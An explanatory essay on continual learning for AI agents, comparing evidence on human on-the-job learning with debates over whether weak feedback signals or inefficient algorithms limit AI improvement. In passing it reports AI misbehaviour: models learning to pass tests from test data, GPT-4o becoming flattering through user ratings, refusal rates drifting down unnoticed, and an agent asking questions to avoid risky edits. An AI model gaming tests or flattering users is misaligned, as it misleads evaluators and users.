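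These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Initiative doesn't estimate how likely they are, but the second resembles GPT-4o's shift towards flattery. The Initiative also warns that conversations from constant testing could enter the training data and teach the model to pass tests. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of training, although repeatedly choosing versions by their test scores has a similar effect.

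One reply is that a model can learn from its users without changing while they use it, as Composer does through Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle. On this view, learning in use is just a faster release cycle, and developers can test every checkpoint.

This reply works for quick automatic tests but not for slow ones. A five-hour cycle can produce about 1,750 versions a year. To find out whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, experts have to probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests, and they can't repeat that work for every version. If each version has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault that the quick tests miss, the chance that at least one such version reaches users within a year is about 83%.

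Slow changes can also go undetected when tests compare each version only with the one before. For example, if each update lowers the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, and the test detects only drops of two points or more, the rate will fall by ten points after 100 updates, or about three weeks, without the test detecting it. The developer could detect the decline by comparing every version with the last one that experts tested in full.

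The Initiative proposes a "drift bound" along these lines, which would require a new evaluation once the model had moved too far from the tested version. That distance is hard to define because a small change in the weights can alter behaviour a great deal. Morris and colleagues, for example, achieved this by training only 13 numbers. A bound based on behaviour avoids this problem, but evaluators must know which behaviours to measure.

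The Initiative also suggests logging what the model learns, keeping safety behaviour in components that don't change, and checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. It acknowledges that none of its policy proposals is fully developed and that the tools for such internal checks don't exist yet.

Private memories and adapters multiply the number of systems to test. If a thousand firms each have their own adapter, every checkpoint of the shared model produces a thousand different models. The Initiative considers memory less of a problem because a developer can delete a harmful document, but the developer has to know which document is harmful. An agent with six months of notes may behave differently from the one that evaluators tested with an empty memory, even if its weights haven't changed.

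## How human workers learn on the job

Economists usually describe learning at work with a learning curve, which relates the cost of making something to the number already made:

cost of the Qth unit = a × Q^(−b).

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). On an "80% curve" this factor is 0.8, so b is −log2 0.8, or about 0.32. Suppose a new developer at the invoicing firm needs 10 hours for her first tax-rate change and then improves along such a curve.

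| Tax-rate change | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 10 |
| 2nd | 8 |
| 4th | 6.4 |
| 8th | 5.1 |
| 16th | 4.1 |
| 32nd | 3.3 |

Each further 20% cut in time takes twice as many repetitions as the last. Her time falls to half the original at about the ninth change and to a quarter at about the 74th, so she will improve slowly if the government changes the rate only once a year.

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) estimate that actual gains range from a few percentage points for some work that people do alone to as much as tenfold for group work such as assembling airframes. (On an 80% curve, a tenfold gain takes about 1,300 units.) But much of what looks like learning from practice comes from early spending, for instance on workforce training or extra engineers. Fitting a curve to the firm's records would therefore overstate the gains from the developer's practice, because it would include improvements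 that came from this spending.

### Where a factory keeps what it learns

The curve also doesn't show who has learned. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied this using detailed records from a car assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of production. When a second shift started, its defect rate was already about as low as the first shift's. Workers were an important channel through which the plant acquired knowledge, but they didn't retain most of it themselves. Levitt and colleagues consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work. For example, if a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping, an engineer can alter the tool that fits it, and later workers at that station will fit the seal correctly without knowing about the problem.

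An AI agent with fixed weights can benefit from this kind of learning too. After the refund mistake, the invoicing firm can add a test for old refunds and a line to its coding instructions, which will make the next developer, human or AI, less likely to repeat the mistake. Somebody still has to notice the fault and work out what to change. This kind of learning is also easier in a car plant, because the same few hundred operations recur on every car, while much of a developer's work comes up only once.

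### Feedback that makes people worse

Much of what an individual worker learns comes from being told how she is doing, but this feedback doesn't reliably improve performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from studies of feedback on performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average worker above about 66% of those who received none. But in more than a third of the cases, performance got worse. Neither chance variation between small studies nor the difference between praise and criticism could account for this. In a later article, Kluger and DeNisi note that the finding contradicts the common belief that feedback mostly helps.

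Their explanation, which they called preliminary, is that feedback directs attention and helps less the more it shifts attention from the task to the person. For example, "Refunds for goods sold before the change must keep the old rate" directs a developer to the code, while a developer told "You're careless with tax" may focus on answering the criticism instead of looking at the refunds.

A language model presumably has no pride to defend, so the harm that accurate feedback did here may not carry over. Such feedback can still backfire for other reasons, as it did when Gumaan's small models copied the failed calls they had just been told about.

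### Advice from colleagues

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in a call centre where human agents sell television, phone and internet services. These agents had good conditions for learning on their own. The phone system sent each call to a random available agent, so nobody had better customers for long. The average agent took 62 calls a week, and agents earned more when they sold more. Yet an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Managers attributed part of the difference to knowledge, such as when to ask what a customer needs and which products to bundle.

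To test whether that knowledge could spread, the researchers paired 653 agents with randomly chosen partners for four weeks. One group of pairs only saw their joint results displayed. A second group received a worksheet that asked them to describe their hardest call of the week and write down their partner's advice, and those who completed it could meet again over a free lunch. A third group had no worksheet but could earn a reward for raising the pair's joint revenue, and a fourth had both the worksheet and the reward. The researchers assigned whole teams to these groups. They also tracked 83 agents in a distant office who did not know about the experiment.

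| Arrangement | Gain in revenue per call, four weeks | Gain 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with worksheets | 24% | 18% to 21% |
| Joint rewards | 13% | None detectable |
| Both | Similar to meetings alone | 18% to 21% |

(The journal version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020) gives the average gain from the meetings more cautiously, as more than 15%.)

The rewards seem to have increased effort only while they were being paid, whereas the meetings had a lasting effect. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained practical advice on selling, and the agents who had written down such advice kept the largest gains. Others had recorded only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Weak sellers gained most when paired with strong ones, whose own sales held steady.

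These agents had received a quick, clear result from every call, over hundreds of calls in a couple of months, but had not discovered what a colleague a few desks away could tell them over lunch. They knew who the best sellers were and believed that help from them would raise their own pay, but having to ask stopped them. One agent spoke of an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings had given her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers.

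*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) found that how easily people ask questions also depends on where they sit. It studied software engineers at a large online retailer, whose work closely resembles the invoicing agent's because colleagues had to review every change before it went into the live code. Until 2020, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Everyone then worked from home during the pandemic, which removed the difference. If sitting together increased feedback, the teams that had sat together should have lost more of it than the split teams.

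Before the offices closed, engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9% more review comments per change than engineers on split teams, and afterwards only 7.1% more. Following the same individuals over time, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting together increased comments by 18.3%, or about 1.5 per change. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so it is unlikely that these engineers just had projects that needed more review. About half the effect came from follow-up exchanges. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their team asked 48% more follow-up questions about the comments they received.

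Engineers seem to have learned from the extra feedback. After the offices reopened for three days a week, engineers whose teammates worked on the same site were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that the firm immediately undid the whole change. This is a large reduction, since such bugs occurred in 3.5% of changes overall, and it was nearly twice as large for newcomers. Sitting with teammates also had a lasting effect. During the closure, when everybody worked from home and received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their team were about 3 percentage points less likely to introduce such bugs than those who hadn't.

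The link from comments to better code is an inference, though. The retailer supplied comment text only up to the end of 2020 and quality measures only from then on, so nobody could trace an avoided bug to an earlier comment. The groups compared after the reopening were also less similar, because engineers on scattered teams tended to be older and to have been with the firm longer.

Engineers received strikingly little written feedback. An engineer typically made two changes a month to the main code and received 6.5 comments on each, averaging 16 words, or roughly 200 words a month. Engineers also received feedback in conversation, which the study couldn't count. Outside engineers judged that 51% of a sample of the comments explained the reasoning behind them. One manager said the firm asks its senior people to explain their reasoning so that engineers also learn from reviews.

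Teaching took up the senior engineers' time. Before the closure, senior engineers who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer changes a month than those on split teams, a large difference given that the typical engineer wrote two a month.

### Where experience fails to teach

Some people do a job for decades without getting better at it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, described two conditions under which practice produces reliable intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). First, the environment has to be regular, meaning that the cues a person can observe predict what will happen. Second, the person needs an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Long-range political forecasting isn't regular enough, so people learn little from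 even a lifetime of forecasts. A radiologist who never hears about her patients' outcomes works in a regular environment, because scans do reflect disease, but she can't learn from her mistakes because she doesn't find out which scans she misread. Kahneman and Klein add that a person's confidence doesn't indicate whether her judgment was formed under these conditions.

The invoicing firm has tasks of both kinds. The tax on a refund follows fixed rules, so a developer could learn to calculate it correctly if she heard about each of her mistakes. A particular customer's renewal depends on prices, rivals and a budget meeting she knows nothing about, so she could still predict it wrongly after watching renewals for thirty years.

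Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished "kind" from "wicked" learning environments in *Educating Intuition* (2001). Feedback in a kind environment accurately shows the results of a person's judgments, while feedback in a wicked one is missing, late or misleading, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. He was probably infecting them, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions. The agents that ran the simulated wholesaler made a milder version of the same mistake when they took low sales from an empty shelf as proof of low demand.

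Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of how the quality of doctors' care relates to their years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. Only four found any improvement with experience, and in two of those the improvement later reversed. This doesn't prove that doctors stop learning, because most such studies compare doctors of different ages, and the older ones trained when different treatments were recommended.

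*Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (Goldberg et al., 2016) tracked the results of 170 therapists with more than 6,500 patients, over an average of nearly five years per therapist. The therapists were competent, since their patients did about as well as those in clinical trials. Some therapists improved with experience, but on average their results got very slightly worse.

A therapist might learn little from her cases because their outcomes are hard to interpret. A patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up, and one who gets better might have improved anyway. The therapist also never sees how the same patient would have fared with a different approach, the same selective feedback that limits a hiring manager. Intelligence, good training and a desire to help don't supply the missing information.

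### What an AI agent could copy

The therapists' case suggests that the model isn't always to blame when an agent fails to improve. A human developer will also keep making the same mistake if the invoicing firm never tells anyone which refunds were wrong. Reporting each corrected refund to whoever wrote the code would help a person, and could help an agent too if it can store what it learns.

The example of the software engineers suggests that the learner matters too, because a couple of hundred words a month is very little data by machine learning standards. People learn a lot from a short correction because they combine it with what they already know. For example, a developer who knows how firms trade will see that the reviewer's comment about goods sold before the tax change doesn't settle which date counts as the date of sale, since the customer may order, receive the goods, get the invoice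 and pay on different days. For most sales, all four dates fall on the same side of the change, so any reading of the rule gives the right tax. If one sale in 50 straddles the change, 49 out of 50 verdicts on finished refunds won't help her work out which reading is correct, but she can find out by asking the reviewer one question.

She may also ask herself why the mistake happened. If the program looks up today's rate whenever it needs one, then credit notes and late corrections to old invoices, which the reviewer didn't mention, are probably wrong too, and she can fix them before anybody complains.

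A current agent can do most of this. A large language model has read enough about invoicing to list the four dates, and it can search the code for other places that use today's rate. Sending the reviewer a question is technically easy, and the agent needn't overcome the shyness that kept the salespeople from asking. It can ask for the reason behind a correction and save that along with the rule. It can learn from a better colleague, much as Tablan and colleagues' banking agents improved when each received the other's notes. It can also look for evidence that its own actions haven't shaped, as Hogarth's physician should have done, for example by having the accountant check a few refunds it was sure about.

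Answering questions takes people away from their own work. The retailer's senior engineers gave up a good part of their output to teach, and a firm running many agents could overwhelm its few experts. Training an agent to ask questions can also go wrong, as when Composer learned to ask them to avoid risky edits. To save experts' time, an agent could borrow from the call centre's worksheets and collect its hardest cases over a week, then take them to the accountant in one short meeting.

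The habit of noticing that there is something to ask is harder to copy. Patel's editors picked up small things about his audience without his prompting, whereas an agent that is wrongly certain about refunds has no reason to put them on the worksheet. Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Some agents in the simulated wholesaler worked out that their missed deliveries were driving customers away, but still didn't protect them.

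## Whether weak signals or inefficient algorithms are the bottleneck

Researchers disagree about whether deployed AI systems fail to improve mainly because they lack good signals or because their algorithms use those signals poorly, and some think neither problem matters much yet. A therapist who never hears how her former patients are doing has the first problem. The simulated wholesaler's agents had the second, since they wrote down why their customers were leaving and then carried on as before. The answer affects what a firm should pay for, because better signals require more checks, records and expert comments, while a better learner requires new training methods.

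### The case against the learner

Dwarkesh Patel thinks work already produces enough information, but training wastes it. He argues that a single session can give a person more than enough to learn from but is too little to train a more capable model. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and says this work hardly improves the models even though it reveals their real mistakes. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who gets ever more case studies but has never had an internship.

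Patel suspects that the main obstacle is the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, rather than the design of the networks. He sees self-distillation as a promising replacement because it needs no outside reward, only a model that can learn the right things within its context. That condition is demanding. If nobody mentions old refunds during a session, the model given the whole session has no more information about them than the model without it.

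The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel in 2025 that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more than Patel allowed. He guesses that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or their own check, and then learn a lot from that one case. Current AI systems are worse than people at robust self-verification, which means judging their own work correctly even when training rewards them for exploiting errors in that judgment. They are also less sample-efficient, partly because they are worse at working out what caused a result. Greenblatt thinks both gaps are differences of degree and are shrinking. Asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that the public evidence wasn't great and pointed to AI companies' strong incentive to improve sample efficiency.

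Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed blame the learning methods more directly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Javed says the problem is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on one example damages what it learned before. Cursor avoids this by combining examples from many users, but Javed objects that a user who wants to teach her own copy something specific then has to compete with everyone else. Most systems also have only a single stream of experience to learn from.

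Sutton and Javed propose two changes. The first is to give every weight its own step size:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and αᵢ is the step size, which determines how far the weight moves. The system learns the step sizes from experience, and most of them become tiny. A correction about refunds could then change the few weights that need to change and leave the rest nearly untouched. RMSProp and Adam, two common training methods, already scale the step for each weight, but Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment in which both proved unsuitable for adapting step sizes in a simple continual-learning problem.

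The second change is meant for networks that never stop training. A network's random initial weights give training many different features to build on, but training gradually uses up this variety. Sutton and Javed's method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then shows which of them are useful.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed describe a plan for the next couple of years, not a large language model that already learns this way. Javed says developers couldn't simply apply the methods to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the start along with everything else. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas, so they have a stake in the diagnosis.

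On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert names two narrower obstacles and expects both to be overcome. Training has to assign credit across episodes of millions of tokens, and it has to learn from episodes that earlier versions of the model produced. The second obstacle matters for long tasks because the model may have changed several times before an episode ends.

### The case against the signals

Sutton also co-wrote a well-known argument for better signals, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton object that human raters usually judge an AI system's answer before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters underrate. They would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what an action did in the world. A report from somebody who ate a cake is grounded, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe.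 Silver and Sutton expect "no shortage of grounded signals" and list costs, error rates, sales and exam results among many others. They also think today's technology is a strong enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms.

Having many measurements doesn't guarantee useful evidence about a particular action, though. The invoicing firm can measure costs, errors and renewals, but a cheaper process may cause more errors, and a renewal is weak evidence about how the system handled one tax rule. Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that combines the measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal and adjusts it when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning. But satisfaction is also a proxy, as OpenAI found when user ratings helped to make GPT-4o too flattering.

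The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that systems need contact with the world but objects that an account built around reward neglects what people learn from one another through language. The reviewer's comment on refunds supports this objection, because the firm could measure its invoices for years without finding the legal rule she stated in one sentence.

*The Missing Step Between Agents and Continual Learning* argues from practical experience that weak signals are the bottleneck. Its author helps build a system that runs advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. When an ad fails, Meta returns an error but no causal explanation that the system could learn from. The author therefore thinks deciding which memories to trust is harder than remembering.

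Kongsilp's nightly training is the best evidence for this view, since it worked when the lessons were sound, but misreading a single thank-you could ruin a model. Behdin and colleagues concede that a system can learn nothing without any reward, but they complain that many firms have trustworthy signals and still don't update their models. Lyft used its signals in a matching system that updates itself, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. For a firm in the position Lyft was in before that system, the obstacle is connecting the signal to the algorithm safely, not the quality of either one.

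### The view that neither limit matters yet

Inefficient training may not matter, because it happens once and its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took roughly this position in a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He accepts that models need far more text than any person reads, but he thinks pre-training replaces part of evolution as well as part of a lifetime's learning, because a model starts with random weights and a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution.

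A model can process a million tokens at once, which Amodei says would take him days or weeks to read. If a million tokens covered one week of work, six months would require about 26 million. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. He also sees a good chance that AI companies will solve continual learning within a year or two, but he doesn't think most of AI's economic value depends on it.

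Amodei's main example is coding. He said users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code into its context. Patel answered that few other jobs have such a complete written record. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it shows that reading can replace months of learning on the job. Both were right about coding, but Amodei's argument extends only to jobs where somebody has written down what a newcomer needs to know. The invoicing agent can read the refund code, but it can't read the finance director's reasons for distrusting one customer if nobody has written them down.

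The two also disagree about what the companies' spending implies. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay for training environments in which models practise using a web browser or Excel. If models could soon learn on the job, he argues, this practice would be pointless. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalise, not to cover every skill in training. Early language models began to generalise only when developers trained them on a broad range of text, and he expects the same from a broad range of tasks.

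Patel gives the counterexample of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel agrees, but the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and she has many other small tasks like this one. Building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved. He writes that people are valuable because they don't need a training programme built for every small task.

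A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that running many copies of an AI could make up for inefficient learning. Tens of thousands of copies could collect data, identify the skills they lack and build their own training environments. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, they might acquire a skill sooner. But the commenter concedes that they couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

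Agents may also fail for lack of general competence before learning becomes the limit. In 2025, Greenblatt thought that coding agents couldn't match people who had three hours for a task, usually because the agents got confused or managed long jobs badly. METR's rough estimate of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this limit has since risen. Yet the wholesaler's agents, which included newer models, often stocked far less than their own forecasts called for. More feedback about demand would have done little to help an agent that didn't act on its own forecasts.

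### Changing one thing at a time

One way to compare the two limits is to improve either the feedback or the learner while keeping the other the same. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with artificial errors allows both comparisons. Without feedback, Qwen3-8B left 51% of the errors unrepaired and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash left 14%. The table, calculated from the published repair rates, shows what share of these errors disappeared when the models received feedback.

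| Feedback | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| There is an error | 22% | 29% |
| How to fix it | 63% | 71% |

Better feedback added about 40 percentage points for either model, while using the stronger model added 7 or 8 with either kind of feedback. But the models only revised answers within a session, and the errors Gemini left were probably the harder ones. The best feedback also included the solution, which tests whether a model can follow advice more than whether it can learn.

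In experiments that make lasting changes to a system, both the learning signal and the algorithm have large effects. Kongsilp's shopping models did far better when they learned from true outcomes than when they learned from their own judgments of their work, and the agent in the τ-bench memory study gained more from corrections than from verdicts. These two results suggest that weak signals are the bottleneck.

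Other results suggest that the learning algorithm is the bottleneck. Song and colleagues compared two ways of training a model with critiques from the same source. On logic puzzles, the model did far better when it was trained to produce the improved answer without the critique than when the critique was only inserted between two attempts, though the difference in mathematics was small. SDPO likewise outperformed GRPO on programming problems, partly because it learns from error messages that GRPO ignores.

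Results from games and robots support the same conclusion. Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to practise. It learns more from those two hours by playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Behdin and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects from 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000. The reduction came from research on transferring skills from simulation, so simulated practice replaced most of the real practice. A firm could copy this method only if it could simulate its customers well.

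Another test is to have people learn from the same records as the model, as happened with the simulated wholesaler. Bansal and colleagues based some of their longer instructions on rules they had found in the training records, so the records probably contained useful lessons that the model had missed. But the researchers also drew on their own knowledge of how shops work. A firm could still run a similar test before buying a better learner. If a competent newcomer can't work out from the feedback what the agent should do differently, the problem is the feedback.

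This evidence does not show which limit is larger in general, because each experiment improved either the critiques or the training method by an arbitrary amount, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. A better test would train four versions of a strong model, combining either verdicts or corrections from real work with either an old or a new training method, and measure all four on new tasks months later. The invoicing firm has too few tasks to run this test alone.

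### Why the two limits interact

A better learner can get more out of the same correction, as when a developer reads a comment about refunds and also checks the credit notes. But no learner can extract information that the signal doesn't contain. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If X is the fact that the agent needs, Y the signal, and Z whatever the agent learns from Y alone, then

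I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Prior knowledge can make a signal more useful, because a learner that has read tax law needs less from the reviewer. It can't help if the signal would have been the same whatever the truth was. If the accountant never sees refunds and thanks the agent equally warmly for right and wrong ones, I(X; Y) is zero, and a thousand thank-yous contain no more than one.

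Signals between these extremes can be very weak. In the earlier example of the unclear date of sale, only one sale in 50 straddled the tax change. If the agent considers two readings of the date equally likely and follows one of them, an accurate verdict on an invoice provides about 0.01 bits of information on which reading is right. Even a perfect learner would need 146 successful invoices in a row to be 95% sure of its choice.

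A single answer from the reviewer would provide the full bit of information. A good learner might think to ask, or might look for a sale that straddles the change and have the accountant check it. Here a better learner gets a better signal, so weak signals and inefficient algorithms aren't fully separate limits. Greenblatt's robust self-verification also involves both, because it is an ability of the model that produces the feedback the model learns from.

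### The likelier limit in different kinds of work

Whether weak signals or inefficient algorithms limit learning more depends on what feedback is available on a job's results. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Likelier limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The learner | Tests are fast and repeatable, and reviewers explain faults, but one firm produces too few examples for current training. Signals are weaker for maintainability. |
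| Customer support | The signal | Conversations are plentiful, but customers often can't see whether the agent did what it promised. Checks of the final records could fix much of this. |
| Sales | The signal, mainly its lack of causes | Each call has a clear result, but the result doesn't show which words or offers mattered. Advice from better sellers helps. |
| Company strategy | The signal, with the learner close behind | Results are late and few, nobody can replay a decision, and luck and rivals affect every outcome. |

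Patel would dispute the last row. He argues that fields such as building a business call for a more efficient learner, because information in them is scarce and nobody can produce more of it in a data centre. He is right that an agent with little evidence has to use it well. But a founder's success doesn't prove that she learned the right lessons, since someone with the same strategy and worse luck may have failed. When feedback is this misleading, in what Hogarth called a wicked environment, a faster learner may only become confident in a false lesson sooner.

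### Would a solution bring a sudden gain?

In his June 2025 essay, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once they could learn on the job. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so one model would in effect learn every job at once. He expected this model to become superintelligent quite quickly, perhaps without further progress in its algorithms. He also expected plenty of warning, because competing companies would release early, broken versions first.

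By December, he was describing a more gradual process. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thought that rivals would soon copy the first version, and that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years after it. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

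Patel's 2026 scenario for the end of 2027 shows how much even a better learner would depend on its signals. An agent works beside a user for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs up the base model absorbs what the agent learned. That single bit decides whether a week of lessons enters the weights. If the agent has been getting refunds wrong and the user hasn't noticed, more efficient training will build the mistake into the weights sooner.

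In reply to the idea of a sudden gain, Greenblatt argues that improvement may be slow even after researchers know how to make AI systems learn efficiently from each example, if doing so takes a lot of computing power. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected AI companies to reach training runs of 10²⁷ soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. A model that learned as well as the best people from the same amount of computation would then be vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore expects that AI systems will either learn less efficiently than people for some time or need more computation for each example.

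EfficientZero's imagined games are an example of that trade. Patel suggests that future models could similarly build simulations of their work and practise in them, though he calls the idea speculative. If such practice cost €50 per lesson, it would be cheap for a tax rule that a thousand firms share, at five cents each, but expensive for one firm's approval limit, which the accountant could explain in a sentence.

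Better learning methods would probably spread faster than better signals, though no study has tested this. A supplier could include a better method in its next model and improve the agent's work in every job that already has good signals. Missing signals usually have to be collected separately in each field. An invoicing firm has to link refunds to the original sales, a hospital has to follow patients after they leave, and a sales team has to record what was said on its calls. A breakthrough in learning methods could therefore bring a sudden gain in coding but little change in strategy or therapy.

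Better models might narrow this difference by writing tests, connecting records and asking experts the right questions. Suppliers may also need longer than expected to introduce a new learning method, especially if, as Javed believes, they have to train a model from scratch. But any learner would still face some delays. Silver and Sutton point out that even a drug designed with AI needs trials, which take time, and they think such waits may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.
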